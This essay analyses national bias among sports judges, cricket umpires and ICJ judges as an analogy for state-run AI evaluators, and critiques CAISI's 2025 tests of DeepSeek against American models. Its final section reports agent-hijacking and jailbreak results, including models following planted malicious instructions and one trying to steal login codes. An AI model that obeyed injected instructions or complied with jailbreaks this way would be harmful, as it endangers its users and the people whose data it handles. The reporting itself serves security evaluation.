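When a figure skater had a compatriot on the panel, the other judges raised their marks as well. Each added about a third as much as the compatriot did, but there were seven or eight of them, so together they supplied 70–75% of the skater's total advantage. A study that only compared the compatriot with the rest of the panel would have missed most of the benefit.

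Zitzewitz suspects vote trading, in which judges agree to favor each other's skaters. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian pair beat a Canadian pair that most observers thought had skated better. The French judge said her federation had pressured her to vote for the Russians in return for a vote for a French couple in ice dance, but she later retracted this. Zitzewitz left that competition out of his data and tried every way of sorting the ten countries with the most skaters into two blocs. The best fit put Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one bloc and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other, with China and Japan in neither. These blocs are close to how judges allegedly voted in 2002, when France sided with Russia.

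Later studies give much less support to either pattern. Krumer and colleagues found neither compensation nor trading among ski jumping judges, who didn't give significantly different marks to athletes with a compatriot on the panel. According to Braeunig, they argue that the earlier evidence of compensation largely disappears after controlling for home advantage.

Vote trading is hard to detect in skating because a country may send a judge when its skaters are in good form. Its skaters would then score higher with a compatriot on the panel even if nobody traded votes. Liu and Shen controlled for this with each skater's past championship placements, choreographer and choice of music. The bonus that skaters with a compatriot on the panel received from the other judges fell by half, from 0.27% of the scale to 0.135%, and was no longer statistically significant, except in the marks for general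 qualities such as composition. Even that remaining bonus could reflect courtesy toward a colleague rather than vote trading, since the judges' names are public.

Zitzewitz partly answers this. In his later data, skaters earned no more points for difficulty when they had a compatriot on the panel, which makes it less likely that they were in better form. His bloc pattern is also hard to explain by form alone. Some vote trading around 2002 therefore seems likely, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for home bias, and the evidence that honest judges will cancel out a biased colleague is weaker still.

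### Who appoints the judges

Ski jumping's international federation chooses the Olympic judges, while national federations chose them in figure skating. Zitzewitz found that biased judges were less likely to be picked for the Olympics in ski jumping and more likely to be picked in skating.

Ski jumping judges showed less favoritism in minor competitions than in major ones, perhaps to protect their chances of judging at the Olympics. Skating judges showed more favoritism in minor competitions, where they could show their federations that they were willing to favor their own country's skaters. Tim Gerber, a former American skater, told BuzzFeed News that a country will replace a judge whose marks it doesn't like. The pressure could be more direct under communist governments. The East German champion Katarina Witt said of their judges, "They were told to. They had no choice."

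The comparison covers only two sports, which also differ in scoring rules and culture, so how judges are appointed may not explain the whole contrast. But the incentive to favor one's own country is clear, and it applies to state-affiliated AI evaluators. Their own governments choose their leaders and fund them, as in skating, and no international body can refuse to select an institute that overrates its country's models.

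### Cold War rivals and close competitors

American and Soviet skating judges are probably the closest parallel in sport to American and Chinese institutes testing each other's models. In *The Cold War on Ice* (2007), Sala, Scott and Spriggs analyzed skating marks from 1948 to 2002. A post on the Golden Skate forum, *Figure skating judging and the cold war*, reproduces some of their estimates, in which zero means that a judge agreed with the panel as a whole.

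| Judge and skater | 1948–1992 | 1994–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet or post-Soviet judge, own skaters | +0.86 | +0.57 |
| American judge, American skaters | +0.42 | +0.43 |
| American judge, Soviet (later Russian) skaters | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| Soviet or post-Soviet judge, American skaters | −0.22 | −0.35 |
| NATO judge, Soviet or post-Soviet skaters | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Warsaw Pact judge, American skaters | −0.21 | −0.16 |

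During the Cold War, American and Soviet judges each marked the other country's skaters below the panel average, but some of this gap may be arithmetic rather than a penalty against a rival. Differences from a panel's average always add up to zero. If one judge on a panel of nine is 0.86 above the average, the other eight must average 0.11 below it, even if they are honest. This could account for more than half of the American judges' apparent penalty against Soviet skaters. American judges' favoritism toward their own skaters would explain only about 0.05 of the Soviet judges' 0.22 penalty against Americans, so the evidence that Soviet judges penalized rivals is stronger.

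American marks from after the Cold War are a better test of whether judges penalized Russia or disliked the Soviet style. American judges scored Russian skaters 0.27 below the panel, but skaters from the other former Soviet republics 0.11 above it. Both groups came out of the same Soviet training system, so a dislike of the style would have lowered both groups' marks. A penalty aimed at Russia fits these marks better, although the figures cover only a few years.

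Other evidence suggests a cultural explanation. Braeunig cites two older studies in which East and West German judges gave similar marks despite belonging to opposite blocs, though one of the studies used flawed statistics. For the work of Sala and colleagues, the review lists only the penalty for opponents and no significant bonus for allies. Fuchs and Gehring likewise found little sign that credit rating agencies reward their governments' allies.

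A judge can also penalize a skater for threatening a compatriot's medal, whatever country the skater comes from. Liu and Shen looked at skaters who started within three places of a judge's compatriot. In the second round, the leaders skate last, so neighbors in the starting order are usually close competitors. Judges marked such skaters down by 0.2% of the scale in that round. This penalty is about an eighth of the bonus for compatriots, but a skater who faces three or four such judges can lose over a third as much as one compatriot judge would add.

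When a judge's compatriot had already skated and still had a chance of a good placement, the penalty on the next competitors was 0.26% of the scale. When the compatriot had no chance left, it was practically zero. This difference is the strongest evidence that the penalty is deliberate, since a distaste for foreign styles wouldn't depend on the compatriot's chances.

Heiniger and Mercier found no significant penalty by gymnastics judges against their compatriots' competitors. They defined competitors as the gymnasts who finished just ahead of or behind the compatriot. Judges can't know the final ranking while they are still marking, so this definition may have hidden a real effect. Braeunig reports that the same two researchers later found a small penalty in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, worth 5–7% of the usual spread.

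If AI evaluators behave like the skating judges, they will be hardest on a foreign model that is about to overtake the leading domestic model and fairly lenient toward one that is far behind. Averaging across all of a rival country's models could hide this penalty.

### Testing judges one at a time

A sports federation needs to know which of its judges are biased, which is harder to determine than the average bias across all judges. Heiniger and Mercier developed their method using the international gymnastics federation's data on 21 competitions from 2013 to 2016.

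They take the median of the panel's marks as the true quality of a routine. Then they work out how far an average judge strays from it. Judges agree much more about excellent routines than about mediocre ones. In men's artistic gymnastics, the typical error is 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0, 0.15 points at 9.0 and only 0.09 points at 9.5. An extra 0.1 points for a compatriot is therefore trivial at 7.0 and larger than a whole typical error at 9.5, where it could also decide a medal. Their model is, in simplified form:

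mark = true quality + (leniency + β × compatriot) × typical error at that quality + random error

The test for an individual judge measures leniency by averaging all of the judge's deviations, each divided by the typical error. It then subtracts this average from the judge's marks for compatriots and checks whether the remainder is too large to be due to chance. The test also accounts for each judge's general accuracy, so an erratic judge's result needs a larger gap or more marks to be significant.

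In men's artistic gymnastics, judges gave compatriots an average bonus (β) of 0.43 typical errors. For the top eight in finals it was 0.68, or roughly 0.06 to 0.15 points. The worst individual judges had a bias of two to three typical errors, which for most of them had less than a 1% probability of occurring by chance. Heiniger and Mercier think these judges should probably never judge again. They plot the significant cases but don't report what percentage of judges these represent.

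National averages are a poor guide to individual judges' bias. South Korean judges had an average bias of 0.71 and Dutch judges −0.12, but both countries had good and bad judges. Part of the difference comes from one very biased South Korean judge and two Dutch judges who were unusually harsh on their compatriots.

Dumoulin and Mercier applied similar monitoring to skating in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*. They concluded that the two Chinese judges the ISU suspended in 2018 were certainly biased, but that others were worse. A federation that punishes only the cases that cause a scandal can treat one country unfairly, even when the rule it enforces is fair.

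Naming individual judges as biased is risky. If a federation tests 300 honest judges at the 1% level, it will flag about three by chance. Liu and Shen refuse to publish a list of biased judges because such tests tend to flag judges from large federations who sit on many panels, while the estimates for judges with few marks are unstable. Heiniger and Mercier admit that a judge with only one or two marks for compatriots may have been right when the panel was wrong, and they recommend a video review in such cases.

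The method works only if judges broadly agree on what is good. *Judging the Judges* (2018), a companion paper by Heiniger and Mercier, found the same pattern of smaller errors for better performances in seven of eight sports. The exception was dressage, where judges disagree about what a good performance is. A benchmark on political values would probably resemble dressage. Also, with only one American and one Chinese institute, there is no meaningful median.

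### Dropping the extreme marks

Many sports try to deal with biased judges by trimming, which means dropping the highest and lowest marks before averaging. Trimming can still leave some of the bias in the score. In the invented example, the Polish jumper's total is 54.5 after trimming, but it would have been 54 if the Polish judge had given 18 instead of 18.5. The organizers drop one mark of 18.5 either way, but the judge's higher mark keeps a second one in the total. The Norwegian jumper Halvor Egner Granerud lost a world title by the same margin, half a point, in December 2020.

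Liu and Shen calculate that trimming the extreme scores from a larger panel of nine judges also removes only a small part of a typical home bias, because that bias is too small to stand out from honest disagreement.

Trimming may still make judges score more fairly, since they probably don't want their scores dropped. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) tested this using 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow and judges score each run out of 100. Until the 2018/19 season, there were five judges and all their scores counted. Since then, there have usually been six judges, and the highest and lowest scores don't count.

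Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than other judges did. Afterwards the bonus was 0.125 points and no longer statistically significant. That is a drop of 66%, and the larger panel could explain a drop of at most 20%. However, the drop is not statistically significant in the full data, so it could be due to chance. It is significant in the men's finals, where the bonus fell from 0.635 to 0.105 points, but in the women's finals the bonus hardly changed. One season later, the organizers also introduced an automatic alert for unusual scores, which may also have reduced the bias. The study therefore provides some evidence that trimming reduces national bias, but it is not conclusive.

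Zitzewitz argues that ski jumping, and especially figure skating, trimmed too many extreme marks. An extreme mark sometimes comes from the one judge who noticed a mistake, and dropping it loses that information. Heavy trimming may also make vote trading easier. Until 2002, skating used the most extreme form, ranking skaters by their median placement. A skater whom five of nine judges put first would win even if the other four put her last, so a coalition of five could decide the winner. Five judges allegedly formed such a coalition at the 2002 Olympics.

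Heiniger and Mercier instead recommend heavy trimming for gymnastics, dropping the two highest and two lowest marks in some finals or even using the median. The disagreement is mostly about which danger is greater, because heavy trimming protects well against one or two very biased judges who act alone but badly against a majority that has made a deal. A panel of AI institutes from allied countries would have more reason to worry about a biased majority, even without a deal, if its members share the same slant.

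Keeping gymnasts' compatriots off the judging panel is simpler. The gymnastics federation already does this in most finals on a single apparatus, where only 4 of 740 performances had a compatriot among the judges. In all-around finals, which need more judges, 330 of 1,990 performances did. When Heiniger and Mercier recalculated those finals without the compatriots' marks, the ranking changed in 42% of them, but the medalists changed in only one.

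Liu and Shen want skating to apply the same rule to the leading skaters' countries where possible. They tested how much the choice of judges mattered at the 2026 Winter Olympics, where the ice dance result was angrily disputed online. They redrew the panels many times under the official rules and estimated how each new panel would have scored the same performances. The ice dance title went to a different couple in 45–57% of the draws, depending on how they modeled honest disagreement between judges.

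## Anonymous judges, neutral umpires and national judges

An organization that knows its evaluators favor their own countries can hide who gave which score, appoint evaluators from neutral countries, or openly include evaluators from both sides. Figure skating has tried the first, international cricket the second, and the International Court of Justice the third.

### Secret marks in figure skating

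After the vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, skating's governing body, the ISU, still published the judges' marks but stopped disclosing which judge had given each one.

The ISU hid the judges from the audience, but the judges still knew who was skating, so this was not a blind protocol, which hides the entry from the evaluator. A judge who preferred her own country's skaters could still favor them, so secrecy could only help against pressure from other people.

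There was good reason to worry about such pressure, because a federation that sees its judge's marks can punish the judge for being fair, and partners in a vote trade can check that everyone kept the bargain. Secret marks let a judge promise a vote and break the promise undetected, much as a secret ballot protects voters from bribes and threats. Sportcal reported in 2004 that the ISU's stated aim was "to reduce the risk of outside influence on judges".

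The American skating association opposed anonymous judging because it also prevented outsiders from catching biased judges, and the association kept publishing judges' marks at its own national competitions. Anonymity also didn't fully protect judges from their federations, because a federation that saw no high mark for its skater could guess that its judge hadn't given one.

Anonymity made it impossible to compare a compatriot's mark with the rest of the panel. Zitzewitz got around this by comparing the same skater's scores with and without a compatriot among the judges:

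score = b × compatriot on the panel + skater effect + round effect + error

The skater effect is the skater's usual standard, and the round effect is how generously the judges marked that round. The coefficient b is the skater's total advantage from having a compatriot on the panel, including both the compatriot's own bonus and any help from the other judges. Because the judges are anonymous, these two parts can't be separated directly. Zitzewitz also controlled for skating at home, because host countries seat more of their own judges and skaters may perform better at home.

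The cleanest comparison uses events from 2002 to 2004 in which the judges were already anonymous but still used the old 12-point scale. The average advantage was 0.053 points before the scandal (2,976 performances) and 0.064 points with anonymous judges (3,678 performances), an increase of about 20%. Panels had grown from 8.4 to 11.1 judges on average, which should have slightly reduced the advantage.

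The increase is far from statistically significant. The standard errors are 0.043 and 0.035, so if the two estimates are independent, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.10 points to a rise of 0.12. Anonymity could therefore have eliminated the advantage or tripled it. The ISU had also begun dropping some judges' marks at random, and the scandal itself may have made judges more careful. The study provides no evidence that secrecy reduced the bias and only weak evidence that secrecy made it worse.

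Zitzewitz's later data suggest that vote trading continued. Between 2003 and 2009, skaters with a compatriot on their own panel scored 0.39 points higher in the part of the score that judges control. They scored another 0.09 points higher for each other discipline at the event that had a compatriot judge, even though those judges didn't mark them. The skaters' difficulty scores again showed no sign of better form.

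The ISU had promised to monitor judges itself, but its monitoring seems to have been weak. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* used public documents to rebuild the ISU's algorithm for catching unusual marks, and found that it would have flagged barely 1% of the marks for technical elements. Because the algorithm checked one performance at a time, it also missed judges who gave a small bonus to every skater from their own country.

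Zitzewitz suspects that the ISU partly wanted to hide the problem, because it removed judges' identities from score sheets that it had already published. A statistician, Jay Emerson, then found that the random dropping of marks had switched the silver and bronze medalists at a world championship. The ISU later began shuffling the order of the marks on its score sheets, which makes outside analysis harder but hardly hinders insiders who are enforcing a deal. Zitzewitz instead recommends publishing all the marks, with judges' names, in a ready-made dataset that any outsider can check.

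In 2014 the United States, Greece and Russia proposed ending the anonymity of skating judges, according to Around the Rings' *ISU upholds election changes* (2021). The skating journalist Beverley Smith reports that the vote was 30 to 24 in favor, short of the required two-thirds. South Korea voted to keep anonymity, even though two million people had signed its petition against the result of that year's Olympic women's event. In 2016 the members voted to drop anonymity because they wanted more transparency, according to the Associated Press' *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union* (2016). The outgoing president, Ottavio Cinquanta, opposed the decision, fearing that collusion would return.

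Bias persisted after the ISU resumed publishing judges' names in the 2016/17 season, but outsiders could now see it. BuzzFeed News found that judges gave compatriots an average bonus of 3.4 points across more than 1,600 performances, and it identified 27 judges whose scoring pattern had less than a 1 in 100,000 probability of arising by chance. At the 2018 Olympics, it reported that a Chinese judge had scored a Chinese skater 25 points above the panel's average in a single program. The decline in favoritism that Liu and Shen measured came after the ISU had begun suspending judges, so publishing names probably helps most when somebody has the power to act on the information.

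### Neutral umpires in cricket

In cricket, a bowler aims the ball at three wooden stumps behind the batter. If the batter's leg blocks a ball that would have hit the stumps, the batter is usually out "leg before wicket" and has to leave the field. The umpire has a few seconds to judge where the ball would have gone. In Test matches, the five-day international form of the game, each team bats up to twice, and each turn is called an innings.

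Until 1994, both umpires in a Test cricket match came from the host country. The International Cricket Council (ICC), the sport's governing body, then required one umpire from a neutral country, and in 2002 it required two. *Home bias in officiating* (Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton, 2015) uses these reforms to study leg-before-wicket decisions in 1,000 Tests from 1986 to 2012. The table gives the average number of these decisions against each team per innings.

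| Umpires | Against home team | Against visitors | Raw gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two home | 1.32 | 1.57 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| One home, one neutral | 1.28 | 1.42 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Two neutral | 1.46 | 1.47 | 0.01 | 0.08 (not significant) |

The controls include the length of the innings, the host country, the two teams and the umpires' experience. With two home umpires, the home team suffered about 19% fewer of these decisions. That gap of 0.28 decisions per innings is one decision every three or four innings, though the paper describes it as roughly one every innings.

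Some of that gap may be skill, because teams often play better on grounds they know, but that advantage should be about the same whoever is umpiring. The drop from 0.28 to 0.08 is therefore an estimate of the home umpires' bias, about 0.2 decisions per innings. Similarly, if an American AI model's lead over a Chinese one shrank when a neutral institute ran the same tests, the models' abilities alone couldn't explain the change.

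The main weakness is that the three kinds of matches come from different periods. In 2002 the ICC also began appointing umpires from a central Elite Panel, and in 2004 it did not renew the contracts of three of the original eight. Television had started using ball-tracking technology in 2001. Neutral umpires therefore came in alongside central appointment, closer scrutiny and a real risk of losing the job. However, the gap had already halved in the period with one neutral umpire, most of which came before these changes.

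The result also depends on how one measures the bias. An earlier study by Ringrose measured leg-before-wicket decisions as a share of all dismissals and found no significant evidence that neutral umpires had reduced the home advantage. When Sacheti and colleagues tried a similar measure, their effect was no longer significant. They object that an umpire who wrongly spares a batter also lowers the total number of dismissals, which makes the bias look smaller. That is a reasonable argument for their method, but a result that was significant on both measures would be more convincing.

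Home umpires' bias looks more like favoritism, conscious or not, than a response to crowd pressure. Crowds are usually larger early in a Test, but the bias was largest late, when a decision was most likely to settle the match. With two home umpires, the home team suffered about 11% fewer leg-before-wicket decisions in the first two innings, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 29% fewer in the last two.

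One neutral umpire may also have made the home umpire fairer. With one umpire of each kind, the gap was 0.13. If home umpires had been as biased as before, it should have been about 0.18, halfway between 0.28 and 0.08. That difference is too small to prove anything, but Fernando and George (2022) examined the question directly and found that home umpires were less biased when they worked with a neutral colleague. They attribute this to social pressure from a colleague who is physically present, because evaluation by monitors out of the umpires' sight did not reduce the bias. For AI tests, this suggests that a neutral observer in the room may reduce bias more than a reviewer who reads the report afterwards.

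### Home umpires during the pandemic

In 2020 the International Cricket Council (ICC) temporarily brought back home umpires to reduce travel. *Can Awareness Reduce (and Reverse) Identity-Driven Bias in Judgement?* (Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton, 2024) compares 63 Test matches played between July 2020 and March 2022 with 90 from the period before, when both umpires were neutral.

Home batters suffered 26% fewer leg-before-wicket decisions than visiting batters under neutral umpires, compared with a difference of only about 5% under home umpires, which is indistinguishable from zero. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the home umpires knew their predecessors' reputation, expected scrutiny of every decision and overcompensated.

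Data from the review system provide some support for this. Teams can challenge a decision, which a third umpire then checks with ball-tracking technology. If the result falls within the technology's margin of error, the original decision stands, which is known as "umpire's call". In innings with at least one review, home batters lost an average of 0.21 challenges this way before the pandemic and 0.47 during it. For visiting batters, the average rose only from 0.21 to 0.32. The home umpires apparently ruled against the home team more often in close cases.

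The evidence that the bias reversed is still thin. The change in leg-before-wicket decisions is significant only at the 10% level, and is not significant once the regression controls for the number of reviews. In the main regression, umpires gave about 25% fewer decisions against visiting batters during the pandemic, while the number against home batters barely changed. The ICC had also banned bowlers from polishing the ball with saliva, which helps it curve in the air. That ban could explain the pattern, because home bowlers may previously have gained more from polishing, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. The ICC also allowed each team an extra unsuccessful review.

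The study gives decent evidence that the old favoritism didn't come back, since its return would have widened the gap. Adie, Renshaw and colleagues, in *Home advantage and lbw decisions*, also found no favoritism toward home teams in 4,971 decisions from elite matches in Australia between 2009 and 2016, and in some situations found the reverse. But their study compares home and visiting teams, not umpires of different nationalities.

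Scrutiny may have restrained umpires in 2020, although out-of-sight monitors had failed to do so earlier. One difference is that modern technology can expose a bad decision within minutes, in front of the players and a television audience. Most sports judges don't face a check like that, and neither do AI testers whose benchmarks and raw results are secret.

### National judges at the International Court of Justice

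The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between countries, lets both sides have a judge with an obvious national tie. Under Article 31 of its statute, the court's 15 regular judges may hear cases involving their own countries, and a country without a judge of its nationality on the bench may choose a judge for the case.

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that judges favor the states that appoint them. Judges voted for their home states about 90% of the time and also favored states about as wealthy as their own. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, also found that judges favored their home or appointing states in cases from 2005 to 2016.

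A rate of 90% may overstate the judges' bias, because the cases that reach the court are not a random sample. The court can hear a dispute only if both countries have accepted its authority in some form, and governments can settle a weak case before a ruling. If a country only went to court when the law was on its side, an honest judge from that country would nearly always vote for it.

However, this can't explain a high rate on both sides of the same dispute. Suppose each country has a judge on the bench and the court rules for one of the countries. If both judges agreed with the ruling, one would vote for her own country and the other against hers, so the average rate would be 50%. For the rate to reach 90%, at least 80% of the judges from losing countries would have to vote for their own country.

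A government that picks a judge for a single case can also look for a lawyer who already agrees with its position. That judge may vote sincerely and without any pressure, and the government still gets the vote it wanted. Secrecy would not prevent this. The same could happen at an AI institute if a government appointed a director who already believed that a rival country's models were inferior or dangerous.

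Posner and de Figueiredo also had only dozens of disputes to study, and the votes within a case are not independent, because all the judges respond to the same facts and arguments. The finding that judges favor their own states is still fairly credible, since two studies of different periods agree, but the exact size of the bias is uncertain.

Allowing national judges can be justified even if they are biased. If each country adds a judge to a bench of 15, and each new judge votes for her own side, the two votes cancel out and the majority of the original 15 decides. National judges can also explain their country's laws and concerns to their colleagues. A government that loses will find it harder to complain that nobody on the bench understood its position.

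Partisan judges' biases cancel out less fully when they give scores than when they cast equally weighted votes, because one judge can exaggerate more than another. Suppose an American institute adds 4 points to an American model's score, and a Chinese institute adds 10 points to a Chinese model's score. If both are otherwise accurate, averaging their results gives the American model 2 extra points and the Chinese model 5. The comparison still favors the Chinese model by 3 points, so the institute that exaggerated more benefits.

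Canceling also fails if the other judges lean toward one side. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, tested for this using item response theory, a statistical method, to place judges on a scale according to their votes up to January 2023. The judges divided along similar lines to their home countries in the UN General Assembly. The analysis covers only votes on which the judges disagreed, so it doesn't show how often politics affects the court's work as a whole. But it suggests that the judges who would have to decide a dispute between two rival powers are not all neutral.

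### What each rule needs in order to work

Secret marks can protect an evaluator if three conditions hold: the main problem is outside pressure, the people applying the pressure can't find out what marks the evaluator gave, and someone inside the organization reliably catches bias. Figure skating failed to meet at least the third. A government AI institute would also fail to meet the second, because it publishes results under its own name.

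Neutral umpires appear to have worked in cricket, where a central body could choose them from many countries and replace those who performed badly. But the best umpire for a match may come from one of the countries playing. Sacheti and colleagues note that some commentators therefore wanted home umpires back, to enlarge the pool and reduce errors. AI testing has a smaller pool of evaluators, and a neutral institute that lacks the skill to set up a model properly could remove bias but introduce errors.

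Including a judge from each rival country works only if both countries take part, neither can gain by exaggerating more than the other, and there are enough independent evaluators to settle disagreements. An American and a Chinese institute could both take part by testing the same models, but they would not have 15 other judges to break a tie.

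## The US government's 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Kimi K2

CAISI, an American institute, picked the models and set up the tests for its September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. Because there was no neutral evaluator and every model came from one of the two rival countries, nobody can calculate CAISI's home bias the way economists have for skating judges and cricket umpires. But many of CAISI's choices are public, and most of them have a fairly predictable effect on the result.

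### Which models CAISI compared

CAISI reprinted many of the DeepSeek scores in a later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, like V3.1 and Kimi.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
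| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
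| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks. It solved 84% more tasks on Cybench but scored less than a point higher on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three benchmarks and gpt-oss on six. On capability alone, a company that wanted to run a model on its own machines would probably have preferred V3.1 to gpt-oss for anything except security work.

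NIST's summary of the capability results compares only the best models from each side, which makes the American lead look as large as possible. CAISI's mandate supports this choice, since the Action Plan called for an assessment of international competition and comparing the best models shows who is ahead. The comparison is less useful to a company choosing between downloadable models.

The "best U.S. model" also doesn't seem to be the same model throughout. NIST reported that the best U.S. model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, but on SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 22% more and GPT-5 solved only 15% more. Because every score is partly luck, taking the best result from each side favors the side with more entries. There were four American models and three from DeepSeek, so this favored the American side, though the effect is probably small.

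CAISI's choice of which models to leave out may have helped the American results in some respects and hurt them in others. The trade publication MeriTalk (2025) pointed out that CAISI hadn't included Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, which had been caught producing misinformation and hateful language. Leaving it out probably made the American group look better on safety and politics, but leaving out Google's Gemini can only have lowered the best American capability score. The most serious omission is a model from a third country, such as one from the French company Mistral. Without one, it's very hard to separate a home bias from a rival penalty.

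### The cheaper American model

NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but its evidence is a comparison with one model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini. Across 13 performance benchmarks, that model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level. DeepSeek's list prices looked low, but Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the advantage disappeared once CAISI counted retries and tool calls.

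CAISI picked GPT-5-mini to match V3.1's performance and acknowledged the limits of the comparison, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Matching performance is sound, because a low price means little if the model can't do the task. But a tester with several American models to choose from can pick the one with the best value, so the choice probably helps the American side. An open-weight model also has no single price, because any company can host it and set its own price.

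MeriTalk reported the result as DeepSeek costing 35% more. If one model costs 35% less than another, the second costs about 54% more, so the mistake understated DeepSeek's relative cost. CAISI's cost comparisons have not always favored American models. In 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than the American reference model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Self-hosted weights and commercial services

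CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. Ticong writes that CAISI tested all the models this way, but that can't be right for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights aren't public.

Self-hosting may have lowered DeepSeek's capability scores. Ticong mentions that DeepSeek responded more slowly than the leading American models and had a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of 64,000 tokens. If the server caused these limits, they would have lowered scores most on long tasks. CAISI found its largest gaps in software and cybersecurity, where tasks tend to be long. Daily Security Review notes that developers' own scores were often higher than CAISI's, particularly in software engineering, and that CAISI attributed this to differences in tools, token budgets, task versions and chance. The discrepancy could be as large for American developers as for DeepSeek, so it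 doesn't show that the set-up favored either side.

Hosting matters more for the security tests. In the agent-hijacking test, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, followed planted malicious instructions 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models. The underlying rates weren't tiny. In one test, according to Ticong, the original R1 tried to steal login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models.

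However, the frontier models in this comparison, GPT-5 and Opus 4, were both closed. CAISI found that gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, "matched or exceeded" the robustness of every DeepSeek model, which is a much weaker claim than a twelvefold difference. Some of the twelvefold gap may therefore be between closed and open-weight models rather than between American and Chinese ones.

CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American reference models with 8%. Filters on the developers' servers may have blocked some requests to the closed models, which would lower the American figure. But gpt-oss, an open-weight model, also refused most of the requests, so filters can't explain most of the difference.

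The choice of jailbreak may matter too. American developers have probably trained their models against well-known jailbreaks, so a less familiar one might have narrowed the gap. Testing a common method is still reasonable, because an ordinary attacker would try it first.

These results matter most to a company that builds a product on a model and doesn't want outsiders to misuse it. They are less useful for judging what a criminal could do with downloaded weights. CAISI (2026) acknowledged in a later evaluation that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, and that applies to gpt-oss as well.

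In October 2026, a Chinese AI safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but still had gaps, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The group tested a newer model for different things, so its findings don't confirm CAISI's numbers, but they make it harder to dismiss concerns about DeepSeek's safeguards as American prejudice.

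### The political questions

The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but the underlying rates are low. Ticong gives 5% for V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. If these are shares of answers, the English gap is roughly four to six answers out of 190.

NIST didn't say in its announcement who wrote the political questions or graded the answers. If American officials decided what counted as misleading, they could have graded borderline answers more harshly because the models came from a rival country. One such answer might describe Beijing's position on Taiwan without endorsing it. CAISI's best defense is that it only counted narratives that were both inaccurate and misleading, so a model shouldn't have lost points for a true statement that Beijing also makes. To check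 this, outsiders would need the full list of narratives and the graded answers. They would also need to know whether an AI model did the grading, because model graders can be biased too.

Several other testers have found the same slant, so CAISI didn't invent it. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked R1 and an OpenAI model 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, each in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. R1's answers contained more Chinese state propaganda and more hostility toward the United States than the OpenAI model's. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) asked DeepSeek about Estonia and got fairly neutral answers about the country's independence in 1991 but evasive and ideological ones about recent events. Estonia has no competing model, but as a NATO member it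 isn't neutral.

The size of the slant depends heavily on where the model runs. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. R1 differed significantly from the other models, but a copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. The paper warns that its comparison models were mostly Western and that Eastern ones might have given a different result. The same warning applies to CAISI's baseline, which consisted only of American models.

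CAISI's choice to test the weights probably helped DeepSeek here. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, with over 100 prompts. The chatbots refused to answer or followed Beijing's line almost as often in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin, whereas CAISI found V3.1 much less slanted in English than in Chinese. Public chatbots can have filters on top of the model, which would explain the difference. CAISI's result is therefore more relevant to companies that download the weights, and the chatbot test is more relevant to people who use the app.

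American models are also not a fully neutral baseline. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots, most of them American, on ten false claims that favor China. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and more often in Mandarin. NewsGuard blames the Mandarin sources that chatbots rely on, many of which carry Chinese state content.

Waight (2026) similarly argues that a government that controls its country's media can influence foreign models through their training data. Fortune (2026) reports that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. If the American baseline already contains some Chinese propaganda, CAISI's ratio understates how much of it DeepSeek's answers contain.

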